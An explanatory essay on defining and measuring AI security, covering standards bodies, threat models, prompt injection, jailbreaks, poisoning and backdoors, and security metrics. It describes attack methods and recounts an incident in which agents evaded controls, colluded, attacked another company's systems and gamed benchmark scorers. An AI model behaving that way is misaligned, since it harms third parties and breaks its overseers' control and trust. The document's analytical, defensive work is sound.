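# How to measure whether an AI system is secure, and why there is no standard definition

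## The question and the terms it uses

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on AI systems, such as attempts to extract private data from them, make them act against their users, or disable them. Companies now connect these systems to mailboxes, customer records and internal software, so buyers and regulators have reason to ask how secure a given system is. There is no standard answer because the bodies that write security standards have not agreed on what a secure AI system is or how to measure its security.

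On 21 April 2026 several of those bodies met in Arlington, Virginia, for an invitation-only session called the AI Security Policy Forum. The hosts were OWASP, an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, and the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, took part. So did the Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes catalogues of safeguards for cloud and AI services, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit known for its recommended settings for computers and software. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) also took part. CoSAI is an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its parent organisation, OASIS. BIML is a research group that the security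 researcher Gary McGraw cofounded.

In *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, Goldman (2026), a *Fortune* reporter who sat in on the gathering, listed basic questions that remained unsettled: what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, how this should differ across use cases, infrastructure, third-party tools and underlying models, and whether guidance should focus on capabilities or outcomes. The wording is Goldman's own, and some of it is loose. "Capabilities" can mean what a model can do, including for an attacker, or what an organisation can do to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. An outcome is a result, such as customers' data staying confidential.

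McGraw told Goldman that today's benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, tend to measure how well AI systems perform security work rather than how secure the systems are. Two months later, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark of this kind. It scores models on offensive tasks such as running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). A model with a high score could help an attacker, but the score doesn't measure whether an attacker could take over a product that runs on that model.

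The participants left Arlington with a coordination project, MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists agreement on common definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk" among the first steps. Rob van der Veer of OWASP, who chaired the session, told OWASP's board in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026) that the worst case was a map of existing initiatives plus some issues to align on, including terminology. Even a map would be of some use. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls (safeguards such as access limits or logging) in 25 separate frameworks.

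### The parts of an AI system

Consider a small software firm that sells an email assistant, which summarises incoming mail, drafts replies and arranges meetings. The firm licenses the model from an AI developer, runs it on servers rented from a cloud company, and has connected it to a calendar plug-in that a fourth company wrote. One of the firm's customers is a law office.

The underlying model is a large collection of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. It cannot open a mailbox or book a room by itself; the software around it does that. Suppose a lawyer asks the system to schedule an hour with Alice and Bob next week. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the steps that follow. A program called the agent wrapper sends the request to the model, along with a list of the available tools and a description of each. The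 model produces text in a special format that names a tool, in this case one that checks when people are free. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. In the next round, the model names the tool that creates an invitation. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply, which the wrapper shows to the lawyer, who may not have seen any of the earlier steps. An agent is a system of this type, in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

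| Part | In the email assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The licensed weights | The AI developer, who chose the training data and trained the model |
| Infrastructure | The rented servers, with their storage, networks and serving software | The cloud company for the hardware; the firm for the accounts, settings and software on top |
| Third-party tool | The calendar plug-in | The plug-in's maker |
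| Software around the model | The wrapper, the standing instructions, the link to the mailbox | The firm |
| Use case | Clients' confidential letters, and what the assistant may do with them unasked | The law office, within the settings that the firm offers |

The AI system is all of these parts together, including its users. If a bakery bought the same assistant to confirm cake orders, only the last row of the table would need to change, but a leaked mailbox would do far less harm.

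The split in the infrastructure row predates generative AI. When companies began moving their computing to rented servers, they were unsure who would be responsible for a break-in, and the industry settled on the shared responsibility model. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), the cloud provider secures the hardware and the virtualization layer, which divides one physical machine among many customers, while each customer secures its own data, identities, configuration and applications.

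CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) extends this scheme to AI and aims to assign exactly one accountable party to each component. In its example, an attacker tricks a customer chatbot into exposing personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to the trick and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud company for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The company that built the application is accountable for input checks and for the access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed it is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for when things go wrong. Accountability for a leak from the email assistant would be divided in the same way among the developer, the cloud company, the firm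 and the law office.

However, a firm can be accountable for software it doesn't control. CoSAI makes the application's builder accountable for plug-ins and data connections, so the firm is accountable for a calendar plug-in even though another company writes the code and can change it. The division of responsibility also depends on how the firm gets its model. Rescorla notes that, more often than not, the developer runs the model on its own servers and customers reach it over the internet. Much of the infrastructure would then belong to the developer, and the firm could test the model only by sending it text and reading its replies.

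Even the names of the parties vary. The company that CoSAI calls the "application developer" is the "application provider" in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) and the "AI provider" in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard to which CoSAI maps its own terms. In that standard, the company that trained the model is the "AI producer", though many readers would take "AI provider" to mean that company.

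### Attackers and their methods

Security engineers traditionally sort the harms from an attack by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. The assistant violates it by sending a client's letter to a stranger. Integrity means that data and behaviour change only in ways that someone with authority intended. A forged reply in a lawyer's name violates integrity, and so does a summary that omits an email the attacker wanted to hide. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker who floods the rented servers with requests until the assistant stops responding violates availability without reading or altering anything.

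Which of these harms is likely depends on the attacker, so engineers begin with a threat model, a description of who attacks, what they want, what they can reach and what resources they have. A stranger who knows a lawyer's email address can only send email. A disgruntled employee of the law office can type instructions directly into the assistant. The maker of the calendar plug-in can alter what it returns. A well-funded group that wants the model itself may have months to work and no interest in the law office. Rescorla lists five sources of trouble in a typical deployment: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the external data that users feed it and the external systems that it contacts. Misbehaviour by any one of them, Rescorla observes, can lead the whole system to misbehave.

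Prompt injection is the attack available to the stranger with an email address. The attacker places text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material to be processed as a single stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably stop it from confusing the two. For example, the stranger could send the law office an email containing an order, in an invisible font, to forward the ten latest messages to an outside address. If the attack works, the model follows that order when a lawyer asks it to summarize the inbox. Rescorla reports a milder example from 2025, when a researcher found hidden demands for a positive review in 18 scientific papers on a preprint site. It is unclear whether the demands swayed any AI reviewer.

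In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who wants the model to do something its developer has forbidden. The methods can be very simple. In one example that Rescorla quotes, the user in effect asks for a fraudulent email by describing a novel whose hero, a persuasive ticket agency employee, is about to write to a woman and ask for her credit card details. Other researchers got various models to comply with forbidden requests by writing them in verse. Developers respond with further training and with filters, known as guardrails, but Apostol Vassilev of NIST, quoted by Goldman, says that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt.

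Poisoning happens before the firm has bought anything. An attacker publishes material, hoping that a developer will train a model on it and that the model will misbehave as a result. Rescorla cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which just 250 examples were enough. The email firm gets whatever is in the model's weights and has no practical way to inspect them.

Theft of model weights means copying the file that contains the model. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. A related technique, distillation, captures much of the same value without access to the file. The attacker sends the model a large number of queries and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this over more than 3 million exchanges, which is a tiny number compared with the ordinary traffic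 of a popular service.

Another category is ordinary software intrusion, for example through a stolen password or a server that nobody updated. An intruder who gets into the firm's servers can read the law office's mail without tricking the model. These categories overlap, because a thief will usually reach the weights through an ordinary intrusion, and a prompt injection may give an attacker the initial access for one.

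### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have long measured things that people define differently, such as democracy, and some researchers now apply their methods to AI. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) uses a four-level scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The top level is the background concept, the broad collection of meanings that a word like "secure" carries. Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, usually by writing an explicit definition. They then build a measurement instrument, which for an AI system means a test and the rules for scoring it, and apply it to get measurements.

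Suppose the law office wants to know whether its email assistant is secure against prompt injection. It could define "secure" to mean that a stranger who can only send email cannot cause any message in the mailbox to reach an outside address without a user's approval. To test this, the firm writes 200 emails with hidden instructions, gives each to the assistant once, and appoints a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. In 24 of the 200 runs, the model follows the hidden instructions and requests the forbidden forwarding, but a filter on outgoing mail stops 18 of these requests, so six messages get out. Counting only these messages, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, is 6/200, or 3%. A judge that counted every forbidden request, including those the filter stopped, would report 24/200, or 12%, from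 the same runs.

People can disagree at each step toward that figure. They may have different concepts of security. The lawyers may care only that clients' letters stay private, while the model's developer thinks of security as the model's resistance to hidden instructions. Or they may share a concept but disagree about its definition, such as whether it should also cover a dishonest plug-in maker or whether a meeting's title counts as a message.

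People can also dispute the test. Two hundred emails that the firm wrote itself may be milder than those a determined attacker would send, and judges may not apply the definition consistently. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* criticises two existing benchmarks because their crowdworkers had only high-level definitions and had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, understandings. A test can also fail outright. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2026) cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, that found an AI agent can get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task. Two people who accept the 3% may still disagree about whether it is low enough. It might be for the bakery, but probably not for the law office.

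*Position* (2025), a later version of the same paper, separates conceptual debates from operational ones. Conceptual debates are about whether the definition captures what people care about, and operational debates are about whether the test measures what the definition describes. More data helps only with the operational ones. If the firm ran 20,000 emails instead of 200, it could learn a good deal about how consistent its judge is, but not whether a request that the filter stopped should count as a failure.

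In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024) add that evaluators must spell out the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. For the email assistant, the context includes whose mail it reads, which tools it can call and whether a person approves what it sends. The metric might be the average over all 200 emails or the rate for only the most damaging kind. If the law office has switched off the outgoing filter because it kept blocking letters to clients, the firm's 3% describes a system the law office is not using.

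## Which failures count as security failures

The 3% in the email assistant's test depends on the firm's decision, made before it wrote any hostile emails, to count only failures that an attacker causes. Other organisations count different failures. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 define AI security so differently that a system could pass under one definition and fail under another, even if everyone agreed on how to run the test.

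### Three definitions

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, define security as "the ability of an adversary to exploit an agent" in the setting where the agent runs. They needed this definition for b3, a benchmark that compares how well language models resist attack when used at the core of an agent. They treat toxic output and unreliability as part of "broader safety", a separate subject. Their definition of security and their formal definition of a vulnerability both require an adversary. In the formal definition, the adversary controls part of the text that reaches the model and can use it to change the model's output or the agent's next steps.

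Let m be the model, C the text it would normally receive, and C′ the same text with the attacker's words added. The attacker has exploited a vulnerability if m(C′) ≠ m(C). Taken literally, this definition is very broad, because almost any new email changes the summary of an inbox. The benchmark is stricter. Each test has one stated goal, such as getting a phishing link into a travel itinerary, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to achieving that goal.

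NIST drew a different boundary in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets no standard, but NIST had to decide which risks to ask about. It set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login mechanisms, and concentrated on risks that come from the model. These include hostile data, as in poisoning and prompt injection, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately built into a model. NIST also included the risk that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat" to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its examples, neither of which requires an attacker, are models that pursue the wrong objective and models that engage in specification gaming, which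 means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

NIST's scope is narrower than b3's in other respects. The request covers only agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent. NIST did not want comments on chatbots that don't act autonomously, or on people using agents for cyberattacks, except where these are directly relevant to the security of agents.

Many of NIST's questions were about measurement. It asked how threats vary with the model's capability, the software around it, its tools, where it runs and what people use it for. It also asked how to assess a particular system, since not every threat applies to every system. Goldman found similar questions unsettled in Arlington three months later.

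SecureIQLab, a company that tests security products, instead uses "AI security" to mean a type of product that companies can buy. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) defines AI security as "a runtime enforcement and governance layer" between users, models, outside data and tools. The layer inspects what passes through and blocks prompt injection, leaks, policy violations and unsafe actions. SecureIQLab considered 18 products for its test, including ones from Google, Cloudflare and Lakera, the company where most of b3's developers worked. Eight of the 32 planned scenarios check that a product leaves harmless material alone. The other 24 include hidden instructions in documents, data leaking from one user's session into another's, toxic output and invented academic citations.

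So the three documents differ even on what kind of thing AI security is. Bazinska and colleagues are concerned with what an attacker can do, NIST with a set of risks, and SecureIQLab with a protective product. If the email firm advertised "strong AI security", it might mean that attackers rarely succeed, that the model seldom endangers clients' letters, whatever the cause, or that the firm has bought a good filter.

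### Where the definitions give different answers

The differences matter most in cases where there is no obvious attacker, no obvious victim or no visible failure.

| Case | b3 | NIST's request | SecureIQLab's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot for himself | Counts; one test is of this kind | Outside the scope, unless the system acts autonomously | Counts if the product lets it through |
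| A model leaks data by mistake | Does not count, for lack of an attacker | Counts if an agent does it | Counts if the product lets it through |
| A poisoned model behaves well in every test | Counts only when an attacker can trigger the flaw through the model's input | Counts | Training is outside the scope |
| An agent exceeds its authorised scope with no outside attacker | Does not count | Counts | Falls under the definition, but largely outside the tests |

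A user who talks a chatbot into swearing at him is both the attacker and the only possible victim, since only he reads the reply. Bazinska and colleagues place toxicity outside security, yet one of b3's ten test applications is a mental health chatbot that a user tries to provoke into profanity. They label that test "safety" but include it in the overall score. The two decisions can be reconciled if the user is attacking the operator's rules and toxic output counts only when someone has forced it. Because each application carries equal weight, a model that scored 0.2 on the other nine and 0.8 on this one would get 0.26 overall instead of 0.2, where lower is better. That would mislead a buyer who doesn't care about swearing. Under SecureIQLab's plan, the same conversation would lower the filter's score, and the model would not be scored.

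Suppose the email assistant confuses two clients called Smith and sends one of them the other's letter. By b3's definition, this is a reliability problem. NIST's wording covers it, because sending an email is a lasting change outside the agent and the letter is no longer confidential, although NIST's examples concern models with the wrong goal, not simple mistakes. SecureIQLab tests whether a product stops sensitive data from leaving, so the reason for the leak matters less. An attack success rate doesn't count the mistake, because there was no attack. If the assistant misaddresses one reply in 2,000 and the law office sends 1,000 a week, a reply goes to the wrong person about every two weeks while the attack success rate stays at 3%. The office would find the problem only by checking ordinary replies.

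Suppose the licensed model has been poisoned so that it behaves normally until an email contains a phrase the attacker chose, and then forwards the inbox. The model is insecure under b3's general definition because an adversary can exploit it, but a fixed set of attacks will miss the flaw unless one of them contains the phrase. SecureIQLab doesn't examine how developers train models, though a filter might still stop the forwarded mail. NIST names both poisoning and backdoors, but including them in the definition doesn't make the score reflect the flaw, because this model still passes every test. Evidence of the flaw would have to come from elsewhere, such as records of the training data. NIST asked what documentation model developers could give to the companies that build on their models, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses.

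### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

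METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still took part.

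These findings come from two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on records from OpenAI, and had so many that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also says that its data missed a small part of the activity. The counts are therefore approximate, but both companies have confirmed that the attack took place.

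Whether there was an adversary depends on whose security is in question. Hugging Face had an intruder, and its staff had to respond as they would to any other, though Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). For OpenAI, the question was whether its own agents were secure, and no outsider had attacked them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the events on 21 July, calling them a security incident and filing the announcement under "Security". OpenAI's August technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the field that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

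NIST's request, written six months earlier, closely fits the incident, in which uncompromised models gamed the specification of a test and violated the confidentiality of another company's data. Under b3's definition, an agent going wrong without an adversary is not a security failure. But the agents also influenced each other. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. That resembles a prompt injection, except that the text came from a fellow agent. If an agent can count as an adversary, part of the incident falls under b3's definition.

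SecureIQLab's definition mentions "unsafe autonomous behavior", which seems to cover the case. But its only scenario on excessive agency (an AI system having more power to act than it should) concerns tool use that follows from manipulated output. The plan also excludes standalone products that police agents.

A score that counted only successful attacks by outsiders would be zero for this episode. A broader score would still depend on what the tester examined. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and standing instructions. The figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a favourable comparison, but it shows that a bare model and a finished product can score very differently on the same measure.

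Choosing a unit to count is also difficult. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. A rate per agent treats each agent as a separate trial, but these agents divided up the work and shared what they found. Together they reached milestones that METR believes they couldn't have reached alone.

### Being secure and being good at security work

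ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the attack, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It tests the ability to do security work, which McGraw distinguished in Arlington from whether a system is secure. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning has since compared AI security to software security in 1998. At that time, engineers concentrated on one type of programming error and on trying to break into finished products, much as many now concentrate on prompt injection and simulated attacks. Software security engineers later developed ways to examine a program's design and the process a company uses to build it.

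The Deception Benchmark, the subject of AWS's *The state of AI for security*, is a recent test of how well models do security work. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, built it to find out whether a model can distinguish vulnerable code from code that looks risky but is safe. It contains 14,822 samples, of which 9,695 count toward the score. In some pairs of samples, the code is identical but a network rule blocks the attack in only one of them. About half the samples are vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would catch every flaw but be right only about half the time.

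AWS tested 12 models. When it asked them to classify the code, they wrongly flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. When it asked them to prove that an exploit was possible, they raised fewer false alarms but missed between 7% and 44% of the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, at 79.3%, with a false alarm rate of 24.9% and a miss rate of 16.8%. No model kept both error rates below 10%, which is AWS's minimum standard for production use.

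These results can help someone choose a tool to review code, but they don't show whether a model that is good at spotting flaws would also refuse a hidden order to forward mail. The two abilities may be related. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models tended to resist attack better, with notable exceptions, but they measured general capability rather than skill at security work. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) says that no existing benchmark tests both whether an agent is effective at security tasks and whether it is safe to deploy.

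Abdelnabi and colleagues, whose paper grew out of an April workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, also argue that these benchmarks are unreliable measures of skill. They illustrate the problems with a fictional benchmark, BrokenBench, in which an agent has to find flaws in programs running inside isolated containers. The agent might find it easier to break out of the container and read the answers, which would earn it a perfect score without examining a single program. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the programs under test. They also suggest planting secret values where an honest agent would have no reason to look, so that testers can detect cheating if an agent repeats one.

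Benchmarks also go out of date. If BrokenBench dated from 2024, the training data for a 2026 model could include the same flaws and their fixes, and the model's higher score would partly reflect memorization. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years of release. They propose replacing the tasks regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index.

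A remaining concern is uncertainty while the agent runs. The same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, and an average hides the worst run. Errors in the agent's own code can also distort the result. On BrokenBench, an agent writes a testing program that contains an error, the program crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a flaw that exists only in the testing program.

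The Berkeley finding on eight benchmarks shows that attacks on the test itself are a practical concern. An audit that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite reports similar results, with agents achieving a 100% exploitation rate on benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and command-line work. Some agents altered the test outcomes, while others searched the project's history for clues about how its makers had built the test. The agents did this under instructions that encouraged it, so the audit shows how easily someone could inflate a score, but not how many published scores are inflated.

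The OpenAI agents acted without such encouragement. According to OpenAI, most of them had already found the correct answer by cheating, and went on to attack Hugging Face because they expected a stricter check than the one OpenAI used. If they had just submitted the answer, the benchmark could have recorded a success on a task that no model was able to solve.

A security test has some of these problems too. The email firm's 200 hostile emails will become dated as attackers find new methods. Because the firm ran each email only once, it may also have missed some that succeed only one time in ten.

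### How wide the definition should be

A narrow scope makes it easier to write clear tests. Once a tester has specified the attacker, what the attacker can reach and what would count as success, someone else can repeat the attack and check the result. Accidents are harder to specify, since nobody can list in advance every way an assistant might misaddress a letter. A broad scope also tends to produce totals that are hard to interpret. SecureIQLab plans to weight its scenarios by impact, but a product could still score well overall by catching toxic language and invented citations while letting some client data through.

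One answer is that testers don't need to list accidents in advance, because they can take a month of the assistant's ordinary replies and count how many went to the wrong person. This test is also clear, and in one respect easier, because accidents don't adapt as attackers do. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it again, or to every law office that uses the assistant, so the success rate in a test may bear little relation to how many attacks succeed in practice.

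The argument for a broad scope is that a failure can do the same harm with or without an attacker. A client whose letter reaches a stranger is no better off if it was sent there by accident, and the usual definition of confidentiality does not mention an attacker. Under a definition that counts only attacks, an assistant that sent letters to random addresses could still have an attack success rate of zero. The safeguards against the two kinds of failure also overlap. After an incident with no outside attacker, OpenAI recommended least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs), isolation and strong authentication, which are standard defences against human intruders.

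Defenders of a narrow scope can answer that the remedies overlap only partly. For example, OpenAI also began rewarding its models in training for stopping when a task is impossible, which would do little against a stranger's hidden instruction. Defenders can also ask where a broad definition ends, since toxic language, bad advice and invented citations all do harm. One possible limit, based on NIST's wording, is to include a failure without an attacker only if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. That would include the misaddressed letter but not the swearing chatbot. The proposal is weakest on integrity, because people can describe almost any unwanted action as a violation of it.

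Much of the dispute would matter less if testers reported attacks and accidents separately. In this example, the law office would learn that 6 of 200 hostile emails (3%) succeeded and that 1 of 2,000 ordinary replies went to the wrong person. Combining them would give 7 failures in 2,200, or about 0.3%, which would make the assistant look ten times more resistant to attack than it is.

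## Six ways to define how secure a system is

Even if the law office and the email firm agree to report attacks and accidents separately, they still have to decide how to measure the assistant's security against attacks. They could report the number of unfixed flaws, the share of attacks that fail, or the expected yearly loss. People who secure ordinary software have faced this choice for decades and have never agreed on which measure to use.

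### Why ordinary software has no agreed measure

In 2006, the MetriCon workshop debated whether security is too hard to measure. According to a summary from USENIX, an association of computing researchers, Andrew Jaquith said that a good metric is a number with a unit, specific to its context and gathered cheaply and consistently. He admitted that measurement would eventually need models behind it, but urged his colleagues to start measuring something. Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, replied that software is too brittle for anyone to measure its strength.

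Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, and testers rate safes by how long they resist a burglar. Bellovin argued that software has no comparable figure because one bug can defeat a whole defence, and security programs have bugs too. Extra layers of defence usually add to an attacker's work instead of multiplying it. If a door has three locks with 1,000 combinations each, a burglar who can open them one at a time needs at most 3,000 tries. A burglar who learned nothing until all three were right could need a billion (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). Software layers usually resemble the locks that open one at a time, since an attacker can often buy a copy of the product and work on each layer separately. A bug may also let the attacker skip a layer. Bellovin concluded that software could not have useful strength figures until someone could build layers whose difficulties multiply.

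The email assistant has two layers, the model and the outgoing filter. In the firm's test, the model followed hidden instructions in 12% of runs and the filter missed a quarter of the resulting requests, so 12% × 25% = 3% of the attacks succeeded. The 3% figure holds only for emails written without the filter in mind. An attacker who learns to disguise a client's letter so that the filter never recognises it will raise the success rate towards 12%.

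Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, identified a problem that would remain even if software were less brittle. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but even ten years without one doesn't show that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can disprove the claim that it is insecure.

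The same is true of claims that a safeguard is necessary. To disprove "every secure email assistant needs an outgoing filter", someone would have to find a secure assistant that has no filter, but nobody can observe that an assistant is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding safeguards, but no evidence can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to choose a different random password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to remember about 4,500 random bits, which is like memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

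Redefining security doesn't avoid the problem. If an organisation defines it as meeting a list of goals, it can check whether a system meets them, but an attacker may use a method that isn't on the list. If it claims only that a safeguard improves security, seeing no improvement proves little, since passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of users for several years to detect a difference.

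As a partial remedy, Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. A test could refute the claim "Faced with these 200 emails, the filter will stop at least half of the forbidden requests", but this claim is much narrower than "the assistant is secure". *Guarantees in Security* (2024) presents a more hopeful view of broader claims. It compares them to scientific theories, which people hold provisionally and revise when they find a counterexample. For a security claim, the counterexample is a successful attack.

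Cryptography is a partial exception. In his lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley (2016) quoted the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 2002 prediction that "non-crypto security will remain a mess". Cryptographers can often express strength as the amount of work an attack would take. A random 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles the number, so difficulties multiply as Bellovin wanted. Other schemes depend on a stated assumption. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can read, is secure if a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve. A successful attack would show that this assumption was wrong.

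The exception is only partial because such a proof covers the mathematics, not the program that implements it or the people who hold the keys. The email firm could encrypt every message so well that nobody could read it in transit, but the assistant would still decrypt a message and send it to a stranger if its model followed a hidden instruction.

Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans observe in *Measuring Security* that every security metric requires assumptions and abstractions. The six measures below use different ones, so they can lead to very different statements about the same email assistant. The figures here are invented, except for BSIMM's total of 128 activities.

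| Measure | What the firm might report |
|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | Two unfixed flaws in the server software |
| Resistance to a stated set of attacks | 194 of 200 hostile emails failed |
| Cost to the attacker | Two testers needed three days to find an email that works |
| A proved property | No message can leave without a user's approval, if all mail passes through one program |
| Expected loss | $40,000 a year from leaked letters |
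| Maturity of the security process | The firm performs 45 of the 128 activities in BSIMM, a survey of industry practice |

### Known vulnerabilities

The simplest measure is the number of known flaws that nobody has fixed. Companies keep lists of these flaws in their servers and programs, usually with a severity score for each. The security company CrowdStrike, in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, more than with any other method.

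However, the count depends on how hard people have looked. A program with no known flaws may be excellent, or nobody may have examined it. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, warned against treating a long history of bugs as a sign that a product is insecure today. He preferred to ask how extensively the product had been audited, who had audited it, and how complex the flaws were. His example was Sendmail, a mail server with a long record of flaws, in which the recent ones were complex and hard to spot.

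AI is changing how thoroughly people can search for flaws. Rob van der Veer told Goldman that people can now find more flaws in AI systems, and find them faster, and that developers often learn of them only later. The email assistant's flaw count could triple in a month because someone searched it with a better tool, even though the assistant had not changed.

It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability in a model. Engineers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but they can't trace a model's tendency to obey a hostile prompt to a few specific lines. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, points out that anyone can turn one hostile prompt into another by putting a harmless request about the weather in front of it. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many hostile ones. A list of a model's vulnerabilities would therefore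 have to count methods of attack, such as hiding instructions in an invisible font, but people can divide methods as finely as they like.

### Resistance to a stated set of attacks

Testers can also attack the system and report how often their attacks fail. In penetration testing of ordinary software, experts try to break into a product and describe the ways in that they found. Password testing comes closer to producing a number, because a tester can run a cracking program and count how many guesses each password withstands. Herley accepts that this can be measured, but notes that it doesn't show that people with stronger passwords lose fewer accounts. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident.

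A success rate is a more natural result for AI systems, since a model may obey an email in one run and ignore the same email in the next. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a filter that inspects text can't perfectly enforce a rule that defines forbidden text by its meaning or effect. They recommend that such a rule state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it applies to, and the adversary. For the assistant, the rule might be that at most 1% of hostile emails succeed when they come from a stranger who has a month to experiment but can't see the filter's settings.

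A definition of security has to include the attacker, because an attacker can keep resending the one email in 10,000 that a filter gets wrong.

A low success rate may also mean that the testers were not very good. Vassilev cites a large public competition from 2025 in which, by his account, prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. The email firm's 3% came from its own much smaller test, which offered no prize for getting past the assistant.

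### Cost to the attacker

A bank's safe is secure enough if opening it would take a burglar longer than the burglar has. For software, the equivalent measure is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to succeed. In a NIST news release (2026), Vassilev says the aim for AI is for the "cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources. He doesn't expect a single patch to achieve this, and recommends constantly searching for weaknesses.

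A system costs only as much to attack as the cheapest way in. If fooling the model takes $50,000 of work but a stolen staff password costs $500, the system costs $500 to attack, and making the model harder to fool won't change that. Herley makes a similar point about shoulder-surfing, or watching someone type a password. Attackers may ignore it while guessing is easier, but it could become attractive if guessing got harder.

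Herley's asymmetry applies to the cost of an attack as well as to its success, because tests can show a maximum cost but not a minimum. If two testers who each charge $1,000 a day find a working email in three days, the attack costs no more than $6,000, and a more talented attacker might manage it in an hour. If they find nothing in 30 days, the test has cost $60,000, but it hasn't shown that an attacker would need to spend that much.

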